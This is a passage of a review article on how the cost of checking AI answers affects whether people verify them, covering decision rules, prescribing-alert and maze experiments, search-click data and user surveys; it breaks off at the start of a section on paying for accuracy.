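# Verification cost and whether people check AI answers

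## What checking an AI answer costs and how reliance is measured

Suppose an office worker asks an AI system how much notice a lease requires, and within seconds it answers sixty days. The worker can accept the answer, check it against the lease, or set it aside and read the lease from the first page. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates populations of AI users with just these three options. The choice is hard because language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out.

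Verification cost is the time, effort, money or knowledge a person needs to find out whether an answer is right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that a person detects or corrects, and the unaided baseline is how well people do on the same questions without seeing an AI answer. These measures describe what people do, which can differ from how much they trust the system. For example, a worker may distrust a chatbot but still accept its answer because the workday is almost over.

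An AI's answer often includes both a verdict and an explanation. The verdict is the AI's conclusion, here the sixty days. The explanation is anything given to support the verdict, such as a quoted clause, a list of features or a written argument. Some explanations make the verdict faster to check, while others only add reading.

### Time, effort, money and missing knowledge

Time is the easiest part of checking to measure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a finished attempt. If a person reviews every output, the process can be at most about 3.7 times as fast as unaided work, even if the AI answers instantly.

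Time doesn't fully measure effort, because ten minutes of reconstructing an argument is more tiring than ten minutes of skimming. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what a reader must do to find out whether a scientific claim holds: identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the author's unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claim. An author only has to set out an argument clearly once, but if the argument is muddled, every reader who wants to verify it has to work it out separately.

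Checking an AI answer costs money when it requires a paid database or an hour of a lawyer's time, and these expenses tend to come late in the process. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, assume that people look first for errors that are easy to spot, and that each further error costs more to find as they move to deeper checks (redoing a calculation, comparing outside sources, consulting an expert).

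Missing knowledge differs from other obstacles to checking an AI answer because more time does little to overcome it. A person who doesn't understand a legal clause will catch few extra errors by rereading it, even if they have time to spare. To catch more, they must first learn some law or pay someone who knows it.

Whether an AI tool is worth using depends on the cost of checking its answers relative to the cost of doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), which measures AI tools on financial documents, argues that a tool is worth using even if a person reviews everything, provided that checking an answer costs much less than producing it, as when the task is to copy fixed fields out of a fund prospectus. The tool is not worth using where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

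### When a check pays

Someone who accepts an answer unchecked faces an expected loss equal to the error rate times the loss from an error. Someone who checks pays for the check and keeps only the part of that loss that the check fails to catch. Checking is therefore the better choice when

error rate × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $20. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.90 × $20 = $0.90. For a worker whose time is worth $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 1.8 minutes. The worker should therefore look up the notice clause if finding it takes one minute, but accept the AI's answer if it takes five.

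If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same check is worth $0.18, or about 22 seconds. The one-minute lookup is then no longer worthwhile, though each remaining error still costs $20. Checking is also worth less to readers who lack the knowledge to spot errors. At the original 5% error rate, a reader who would catch only one error in ten should spend no more than 12 seconds checking.

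The simple rule slightly overstates the value of checking, because a caught error still has to be fixed. Huang and colleagues subtract the cost of redoing the work and account for the chance that the redone work is also wrong. If a repair costs $4 and succeeds nine times in ten, each caught error saves $14 rather than $20. At a 5% error rate, the check is then worth 63 cents, or about 76 seconds of the checker's time.

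People decide how long to check as well as whether to check. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an existing error shrinks exponentially with time. A sensible checker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. In Lijo's example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of later trouble. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when the AI errs 10% of the time, about 9 minutes at 5%, under a minute at 1%, and zero below 0.85%.

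As the AI's error rate falls toward that 0.85% threshold, the work gets faster, but the share of answers that go out wrong stays at 0.85% because the checker responds to each improvement by checking less. Making checking easier does reduce that share, because it lowers the threshold. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo reports that it does not hold under other curves.

The error rate in the rule is an average, and a person who could tell which answers were doubtful would check only those. In Ahuja's measurements, reviewers had no basis for skipping any output when tools gave no confidence rating. Requiring tools to cite a source and state their confidence cut the share of output needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

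The person checking an answer may also not bear the full loss from an error. If an error costs the firm $20 but the worker only $2, the check that is worth 1.8 minutes to the firm is worth about 11 seconds to the worker. Huang and colleagues build their model around this gap. In the model, workers who are poor at spotting errors delegate more work to the AI and check less of it than is good for the institution, even though they are acting rationally in their own interest.

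### Habit or choice

There are two rival accounts of why people accept wrong answers, and they give different advice about what to do.

One account treats overreliance as a habit of mind, drawing on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). When an answer is already on the screen, people may never start the slow kind. Researchers who study aviation and medicine call the tendency to defer to automated aids "automation bias". Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced this bias to how people allocate attention and found it worse under mental load. In the newest version of the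 account, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny.

The other account treats overreliance as a choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. Few people, for example, send an auto-suggested reply to an important email from their boss. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this idea to explain why earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation saved little effort.

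If overreliance is a choice, it should fall when checking gets easier, and fall most where the task is hard to do alone but the answer is easy to check. If it is a habit, easier checking should do little by itself, because people who never consider checking won't notice the change. An explanation might even increase overreliance by making the answer feel complete. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) contrasts this possibility with the effect of sources, which do make checking easier. The natural remedy for a habit is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, such as waiting or giving their own answer first. But success with forcing would not settle whether overreliance is a choice or a habit, because Vasconcelos and colleagues can describe a forcing step as a change in effort too.

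Experiments with money test a related prediction, that people rely less on wrong answers when errors cost them more. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and a chatbot that the researchers had set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Among participants who consulted the chatbot and got a faulty answer, 20.0% rejected it. With a payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback, 42.3% did. This increase is consistent with the choice account, but most people still accepted the error. The feedback also let participants learn how often the chatbot failed, so the increase can't be attributed to the payment alone. A separate test with a 30-second limit doesn't fit either account especially well. Both accounts suggest that people would follow faulty answers more often under the limit, but they did so 72.3% of the time with it and 74.6%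 without it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, which the AI they used nearly always got wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, a gain or loss of ten cents per answer cut requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions and raised correct answers from 10% to 17%. People without the AI got 28% right with no money at stake and 33% with it. The stakes therefore reduced reliance on the AI, but people still asked for its advice on most questions. Ten cents is not much, though, and online text hardly covers such details, so checking would probably have taken far more effort than it was worth.

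The overreliance that remains could come from sound judgment or from a false belief about the error rate, so it isn't proof of habit. Biswas gives the case of an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, where accepting answers without checking is the best available policy. If partly right answers count as half an error, a person who follows that policy has an overreliance score of 0.15 despite making no mistake of judgment. A person can also apply the rule correctly but start from the wrong error rate. Lijo demonstrated this with an AI reviewer, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When they gave 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

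The accounts may also be closer than their names suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may default to the AI's output when a task demands more than they can spare. Accepting answers could then be a sensible way to save effort, learned from many answers that were tedious to check, and the habit might persist for a while after checking became easy. The best way to tell the accounts apart is therefore to change only how hard the answers are to check and measure how overreliance changes, as the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues do.

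### Why overreliance alone misleads

Take an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions, and three people who use it.

| Person | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Corrects 10 errors, spoils 10 right answers | 10 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 50% | 12.5% | 80 |
| Corrects 10 errors, spoils none | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 50% | 0% | 90 |

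Judged by overreliance, the person who spoils ten right answers is twice as good as the person who accepts everything. By the final score they are equal, and one of them did a great deal more work. The general relation is

accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − underreliance) + AI error rate × share of errors put right.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a one-percentage-point rise in underreliance (rejecting correct answers) cancels the benefit of a four-point drop in overreliance (accepting wrong ones). If it is right 95% of the time, the same rise cancels a nineteen-point drop. A general rise in suspicion therefore does harm more easily when the AI is more accurate, even though it lowers measured overreliance.

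The relation uses the share of errors corrected because a person can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. On a question with four options, they can replace the AI's wrong choice with another wrong one, which lowers overreliance but doesn't change their score. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that someone guessing at random will match a wrong AI answer 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. An overreliance rate near those levels may therefore involve no reliance on the AI.

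A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer wasn't necessarily influenced by it, since they may have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used a measure designed for this problem. Participants answer first, then see the AI's answer, then decide again. Researchers can then measure how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and how often people who were wrong at first switched when the AI was right. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance alone.

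A score of 80 also has to be compared with what people would have scored without the AI, since it is a gain from 70 but a loss from 85. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In the table, only the third person could meet that definition, and only if their score without the AI was below 90.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. People outside the laboratory usually see the AI's answer first, so they may accept more wrong answers than participants in such experiments do.

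## How often people check: prescribing logs, search clicks and surveys

In everyday use, people don't have to check an AI's answers. It is easiest to measure how often they do when software logs their checks. One such log, which predates chatbots, comes from a simulated hospital prescribing system in which medical students could open a drug reference whenever they liked.

### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

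In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient came with a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students had to prescribe everything except the medicines they thought were mistakes. For three patients, the system gave an alert when the student entered the unsafe medicine. For three others, it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one. For the other three, the researchers switched the alerts off and told the students so, as a baseline.

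Checking took little effort. Each alert linked to the medicine's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference, and students could open the same entries from the prescribing screen. The researchers described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong. They told students to always double-check and to trust the handbook if it differed from an alert, but the system did not enforce this.

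Lyell and colleagues counted an omission error when a student prescribed the unsafe medicine, and a commission error when a student withheld a safe medicine after a false alert. With the alerts off, students made omission errors in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. Missing alerts raised it to 77.8%, but only 28.7 points of that are due to the missing alerts, since the rest is the error rate with the alerts off. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with a false alert, compared with 7.4% with the alerts off, which is straightforward overreliance.

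Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, went back to the same experiment to see who had opened the handbook. They set aside three of the nine patients, because the system had interrupted students while they were reading about those three, and kept the other 720 cases. Students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of them. Thirty-four students looked something up for every patient, and 11 never looked anything up. For the unsafe medicine, the log gives these figures:

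| Alerts | Opened its entry | Missed the error after opening the entry | Missed the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Missing for the unsafe medicine, false for a safe one | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

Students opened the entry for the unsafe medicine about as often when an alert correctly flagged it as when the alerts were off. They also opened the entry for a safe medicine with a false alert 48.9% of the time. They seldom looked up an unsafe medicine that the system had failed to flag.

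The handbook was just as easy to open in every condition, so the effort of checking can't explain that drop. More probably, students took the absence of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe. In terms of the rule for when a check is worthwhile, they lowered their estimate of the error rate too far, since the system was wrong for half of the patients for whom it was switched on. Some students may also have felt they had checked enough once they had looked up the medicine with the false alert.

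The harm from skipping checks is harder to measure. When the alert was missing, 82.8% of students who didn't open the entry made the error, compared with 45.9% of those who did. The percentages for false alerts happened to be identical. But the researchers controlled only the alerts. Students chose whether to open the entry, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

By a rough estimate from the published counts, students would have missed about 65% of the unsafe medicines instead of 77% if they had opened the entry as often as they did with the alerts off. This assumes that looking would have helped them as much as it seems to have helped the few who looked. On that assumption, skipped checks explain about 12 of the 30 points by which the missing alert raised errors in these cases, and fewer if the students who looked were better prescribers to begin with. Much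 of the rest came from students who never opened the entry. Such students caught 42.5% of the errors with the alerts off, presumably from what they already knew, but only 17.2% with the alert missing, so many of them seem to have stopped considering whether the medicine was safe.

Even students who opened the right entry often made the error, although the researchers, one of them a pharmacist, had confirmed that the entries contained the necessary information. Researchers who study automation call this "looking but not seeing". Automation doesn't explain all of it, since more than a third of students who opened the entry with the alerts off also missed the error. Haste may explain some of it. Students who followed a false alert spent 23.6% of their time in the handbook, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. Counting opened references therefore overstates how often people check, if checking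 means finding out whether the answer is right.

The students had little experience of prescribing, no deadline and no real patients, and they received two movie vouchers for taking part. Practising doctors know more, have more to lose and are busier, so the percentages may be quite different for them.

### Verification complexity

The idea that people over-rely on automation most when it is hard to check also predates chatbots. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automated aids. Of 890 papers, 40 met their criteria, six of them in health care. They rated each task for its "verification complexity", roughly how hard it is to establish that the automation is right. The prevailing view was that automation bias occurred only when people had several tasks to do at once, but the review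 found it in single tasks as well. In those cases, people were typically diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and verification complexity was high.

This was an early version of the claim that difficult checks lead to overreliance. The evidence was weak because the studies differed in much besides the difficulty of checking, and few reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it.

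The prescribing experiment included a more direct test, which compared lists of three medicines with lists of eight. Lyell and colleagues expected more automation bias on the long lists but didn't find it. With the alert missing, students made omission errors in 79.2% of cases on uninterrupted short lists and 75.0% on long ones. The test was weak, though, because students did about equally badly on both with the alerts off, and a longer list adds entries to read without making any one of them harder to understand.

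Students seem to have coped with the long lists by reading less about each medicine. When they used the handbook, they spent 33.6% of their time on it for short lists and 19.5% for long ones. Given the median task times, that is roughly a minute per patient, whether the list had three medicines or eight.

### Clicks on cited sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing history shared by 900 US adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

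People may have checked a good deal more often than this very low figure suggests, because Pew Research Center's researchers looked only at the next address each person visited. They could not detect a reader comparing the summary with the text of the ordinary results below it. Someone who ran a second search to confirm the answer was classified as continuing to search, and someone who typed in the address of a trusted site could be classified as having left Google. The researchers also matched clicks against only the first three cited sources, which they collected by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed.

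Many searches also don't call for a check. Someone who has half forgotten an actor's name will recognize it on sight, and an error would matter little. Some clicks aren't checks, because people also follow links to read more. Clicks are a narrow measure, but *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also recorded hovers over references and found rates below 25% for both on every chatbot.

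Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary and 15% when it didn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. Summaries may well stop people from reading further, but the types of searches that produce summaries could also explain some of the difference. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word and only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a question may want a single fact and be ready to stop once they have it, with or without a summary. Pew also didn't assess whether the summaries were right, so we can't calculate a rate of overreliance from its data.

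### What people report

Surveys can pick up checks that leave no click, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for a task. According to Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, workers in this study who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's output reported more. General trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking.

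These results fit the rule for when a check is worth doing. People who are confident in the AI expect it to make few errors, and people who are confident in evaluating its output expect to catch a large share of them. But a person can be confident without being able to spot errors. The workers also rated their own critical thinking, so self-assured workers may have rated both their confidence and their critical thinking highly.

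Lee and colleagues also found a change in the kind of thinking workers did. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes it as a move from producing material toward verifying information, integrating responses and overseeing the task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that the workers also reported less mental effort. The two findings are compatible because checking can take up a larger share of a job that has become easier overall. Neither finding shows how many errors the workers caught.

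In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) distinguish whether people check AI answers from how many sources they consult. "Alignment debt" is their term for the extra work that falls on users when an AI system doesn't suit their language, internet connection, need for reliable facts or way of working. Of the 411 AI users they surveyed in Kenya and Nigeria, 84.6% said they cross-check AI answers against outside sources, most often Google. The median number of sources was one, except among six people who reported all four kinds of problem.

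The 84.6% figure is weak evidence of how often people check, because Oyemike and colleagues counted as a verifier anyone who named an outside source. Someone who looks up one answer a month counts the same as someone who looks up all of them. The sample was also unusual, since they recruited through social media and professional networks, 95.4% of respondents were under 35, and most used AI every day.

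People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources verified more often than everyone else (91.5% against 80.8%). People who complained of slow loading or a weak internet signal verified less often than others (80.7% against 87.2%). Oyemike and colleagues suggest that this is because checking uses the same poor connection. That would be a clear case of verification cost, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

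News coverage of such surveys gives conflicting impressions. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* (BetaNews) reports that many users double-check answers elsewhere, citing a survey by ChatOn, which makes a chatbot app.

Much of the disagreement among surveys comes from the wording of the question. Clear Spark Digital (2026) ran its own survey of 2,127 US adults in April and reported in a press release that 17.4% of AI users always verify the information. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in the same month, and its *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 29.9% of users said they check regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. All of these figures, and the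 84.6% from Kenya and Nigeria, could come from the same group of people, because far more people check occasionally than check every time. *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, in which Finnish consumers also said that they compare AI information with other sources.

F-Secure's figures also give a reason to treat self-reports with care. About 70% of users said they check only sometimes, rarely or never, so at least that many must have relied on an unchecked answer at some point. Yet when F-Secure asked which of a list of risky behaviors people had engaged in, only 30.9% chose relying on an answer without checking it. People may forget unchecked answers that caused no trouble, or may not think of accepting them as a behavior. And 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly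 their own responsibility, which gives them a motive to overstate how often they check.

### Reasons for not checking

F-Secure asked about reasons in two questions, and respondents could choose more than one answer to each. Asked what stops them from checking, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against, 19.2% said checking takes too long and 15.4% said they didn't know how. These are all verification costs. But 34.4% said the answer already looked good enough, which is not a verification cost, and 25.6% said they could check easily.

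The second question was why people don't question an answer further. Of the users who answered, 47.3% said they stop if the response sounds right, more than twice the 21.8% who said they don't always have the time or energy. Most of those who stop when it sounds right (61.2%, or about 29% of all users who answered) gave no other reason.

Stopping when an answer sounds right can be reasonable for readers who know the subject, because they can notice quickly and with little effort when an answer sounds wrong. Among F-Secure's respondents, 53.5% said they use their own knowledge when they check. This works much less well for readers who don't know the subject and can judge only how well the answer is written.

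The habit was also more common among people who use AI more widely. Of those who keep it to low-stakes tasks, 28.6% said they don't question an answer that sounds right, compared with 59.7% of those who use it for many kinds of tasks. F-Secure reports a similar pattern for checking and gives two explanations that its data can't separate. People who use AI for everything may come to trust it in general instead of judging each answer, or people who never checked much may have been more willing to use it for everything.

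Making answers easier to check should help people who have no source or no time, but it may do little for those who skip checking because an answer sounds right.

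## Maze experiments that made checking easier or harder

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 online workers. The experiments varied how hard an answer was to check, so they test the choice account more directly than surveys can.

### The mazes and the simulated AI

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to work out which exit was the real way out. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 cells, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. Six people first tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one got it wrong.

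Participants also saw which exit a simulated AI suggested. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance and made 80% of them right, to roughly match the 83.5% that people working alone had scored in pilot tests. If the AI had been far better than people, accepting every suggestion would have been sensible.

Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw an explanation in the form of a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. The path was a real route through the maze when the verdict was right and always went through a wall when it was wrong. People who saw the path could check the verdict by following the line and looking for a crossing, while the others had to solve the maze to check it.

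Participants practised first, alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback in the main part. People who worked on easy and medium mazes did 30, six with a wrong verdict. People who worked on hard mazes did 15, three with a wrong verdict.

In the first three experiments, participants earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes, or $12 an hour, regardless of how many answers they got right. Wrong answers didn't reduce their pay, so by the break-even rule checking was worth no money to them. Those who checked must have had other reasons, such as pride, enjoyment (a few said the mazes were fun) or a wish to keep a good record on the platform.

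### Highlighted paths on easy, medium and hard mazes

The first experiment had 340 participants. Half saw the path and half saw only the verdict. Within each half, one group did easy and medium mazes and another did only hard ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the path to make no difference on easy mazes, where solving the maze takes about as little effort as following the path. They expected it to reduce overreliance on medium and hard mazes, where following it saves a lot of work. The path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on medium ones. As they had also predicted, people who saw only the verdict overrelied more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

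| Change | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval | What a 50% chance of accepting a wrong verdict would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, verdict only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 | 2% |
| Adding the path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 46% |
| Adding the path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 29% |
| Adding the path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 15% |

The estimates in the table come from a statistical model in which the chance that someone accepts a wrong verdict depends on the condition, the person and the maze. The paper's appendix gives the model's formula but not the unit of the estimates, which is almost certainly log-odds, the usual unit for yes-or-no outcomes. The estimates can't be percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the paper runs up to 154, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. If they are log-odds, an estimate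 of 1 means that the odds of accepting a wrong verdict are 2.7 times lower. The last column converts each estimate for an imaginary person who starts with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong verdict, so its figures are not observed rates.

Part of the rise from easy to medium mazes may come from people who try to solve the maze, fail, and happen to pick the same wrong exit as the AI, rather than from reliance.

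The results from the easy mazes are weak evidence that the path made no difference on them. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes. There may also have been very little overreliance to reduce, since all six testers had solved the easy mazes unaided. The researchers analysed the hard mazes separately, so they did not directly test the choice account's main prediction, that the path would help more on hard mazes than on easy ones.

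The result for medium mazes is inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect, since the estimate favours the path but the interval includes zero. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the same 340 people, gave the same estimate and interval but stated under a chart that the path reduced overreliance on medium mazes. The 2023 paper omits that claim.

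On hard mazes, people who saw the path also gave more right answers than people who saw only the verdict. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the path helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones instead of making them suspicious of both.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected the effect of the path on hard mazes to depend on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but they found no clear sign of this. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, the path made less difference to people who scored higher, perhaps because they were already solving the mazes themselves.

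### Written directions and marked errors

The second experiment changed how hard the explanation was to use. A new group of 170 people saw the AI's route as written directions beside the maze, one word per step ("left, left, up, right"). The directions described the same route as the highlighted path, including the step through the wall when the verdict was wrong, but people had to trace the whole route through the maze to find that step.

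People accepted more wrong verdicts with written directions than with the highlighted path, on both medium and hard mazes. The estimated difference was 1.63 for each size, so a person with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong verdict with the directions would have about a 16% chance with the path. The directions made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts compared with showing only the verdict, on mazes of any size.

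This is stronger evidence for the choice account than the first experiment, because both groups saw explanations that contained the error. It also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. If that were true, overreliance should have been higher with the directions than with the verdict alone. One weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two explanations. They recruited the new group later and compared it with the people who had seen the path in the first experiment.

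In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make errors on hard mazes as obvious as possible. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped at the wall that the AI had wrongly crossed. For another 15, the path continued past the wall but turned blue. The researchers compared both groups with the participants who had worked on hard mazes in the first two experiments.

People who saw the blue path accepted no wrong verdicts. The path that stopped at the wall also led to much less overreliance than the verdict alone (estimate 3.34). It wasn't clearly better than the ordinary highlighted path, because the interval around the estimate of 1.48 included zero (−0.49 to 3.60).

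The 0% comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong verdicts, or 45 decisions. With so few people, the result is compatible with up to about 18% of people accepting at least one of three wrong verdicts. The researchers also treated this experiment as exploratory and registered no predictions. *WebXAII* (2025) provides open-source software that includes a version of the maze interface, which could make it easier to repeat the blue-path condition with more people.

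Besides making checking easier, the blue path let participants skip it. Blue appeared only when the verdict was wrong, and participants had practised with feedback, so they could learn to reject any verdict with blue in it without following the path. Designers can rarely mark errors this way in real AI answers, and software that could detect every error could withhold the wrong answers instead of marking them. The result does show that people don't keep accepting verdicts they know are wrong.

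A person who saw blue still had to choose among the other three exits, so 0% overreliance doesn't mean that everyone found the right one.

These two experiments count against the strict version of the habit account, but a milder version could still be true. The blue line changed what people noticed as well as how much work they had to do, so someone who had no plan to check might see it and begin to wonder about the answer. The ordinary highlighted path could have had the same effect, because it lay on the maze, where people were already looking, while the written directions were off to one side. A cleaner test would make two explanations equally noticeable and vary only the time needed to use them.

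### What people would pay for an explanation

If people weigh effort against reward, they should be willing to give up some pay for an explanation that saves them effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in their fifth experiment, with 76 people. They adapted cognitive effort discounting, a method from psychology that measures how much money people will give up to do an easier version of a task.

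Participants chose five times between doing a maze with only the AI's verdict for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. The researchers lowered the next offer for the explanation option when a participant took it and raised it when they turned it down. The offers should close in on the amount at which the person has no preference between the two options. Someone who reaches that point at 70 credits values the explanation at 30 credits, the amount they give up to get it.

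On medium mazes, people valued the highlighted path 18.6 credits more than the written directions (interval 9.5 to 27.8). Since 100 credits were worth ten cents, the difference was just under two cents a maze, which a person paid $12 an hour earns in about six seconds. People also valued the path 17.0 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

The paper's formula doesn't adjust the offers quite as the researchers describe. Under that formula, the offer to someone who took the explanation every time would end at about 33 credits, when it should have been close to zero. If the experiment used this formula, it probably understated how much the keenest participants valued the explanation.

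The experiment shows that people weigh effort against pay when asked to choose between them, but they may not do so when a verdict simply appears on the screen. Participants were also willing to pay for the path on medium mazes, where the first experiment had found no clear reduction in overreliance. Some may have wanted to finish sooner rather than catch more errors.

### A bonus of fifty cents or one cent

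The fourth experiment varied the reward for correct answers. All 114 participants did hard mazes, and half of them saw the highlighted path. Each person earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

People accepted fewer wrong verdicts when the bonus was 50 times larger. The estimated effect was 0.93, which would lower a person's chance of accepting a wrong verdict from 50% to 28%. In the same experiment, highlighting the path made checking easier and reduced this overreliance more. Its estimated effect was 2.47, which would lower the same chance from 50% to 8%.

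The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how many seconds of checking each bonus would justify. At $12 an hour, a second of work costs a third of a cent. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and participants expect the AI to be wrong 20% of the time, as it was during practice. With the 50-cent bonus, a check is worth 0.20 × 0.80 × $0.50 = 8 cents on average, or 24 seconds of work. With the one-cent bonus, it is worth 0.16 cents, or about half a second. The researchers added one wrong verdict to the main part of this experiment, so apparently four of the 16 verdicts were wrong. At that 25% error rate, the 50-cent bonus would justify 30 seconds of checking and the one-cent bonus 0.6 seconds.

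If participants cared only about money and time, they would have accepted every verdict at one cent, because a check would have been worthwhile only if it took less than about half a second, and nobody can check a hard maze that fast. At 50 cents, they would have checked whenever a check took less than 24 seconds. The measured change in checking was much smaller. Many people probably checked at one cent for the same reasons that people checked for flat pay, and some may have kept accepting verdicts at 50 cents out of habit or because they thought the AI was nearly always right.

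The rule also implies that the larger bonus should have reduced overreliance mainly among people who could see the highlighted path. Twenty-four seconds may be enough to follow that path, but it is probably too short to solve a 50 by 50 maze without it. The published analysis combines the people who saw the path with those who didn't, so it can't confirm this prediction.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for a related choice, in which a person either accepts the AI's verdict or ignores it and does the whole task alone. In their model, someone who cares only about pay and effort accepts the verdict whenever

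AI's accuracy ≥ person's own accuracy − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

By this formula, people had little to gain from solving the mazes alone. In the pilot tests, people were right 83.5% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. With a 50-cent bonus, that difference of 3.5 percentage points is worth 1.75 cents, or about five seconds of work. People's accuracy was probably lower than 83.5% on the hard mazes, which would make the gain even smaller. Someone who knows they are better at a task than the AI can therefore still be right to accept its answer. Holstein and colleagues blame this kind of overreliance on how employers and researchers pay people rather than on how people think.

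### Paying for accuracy in other experiments

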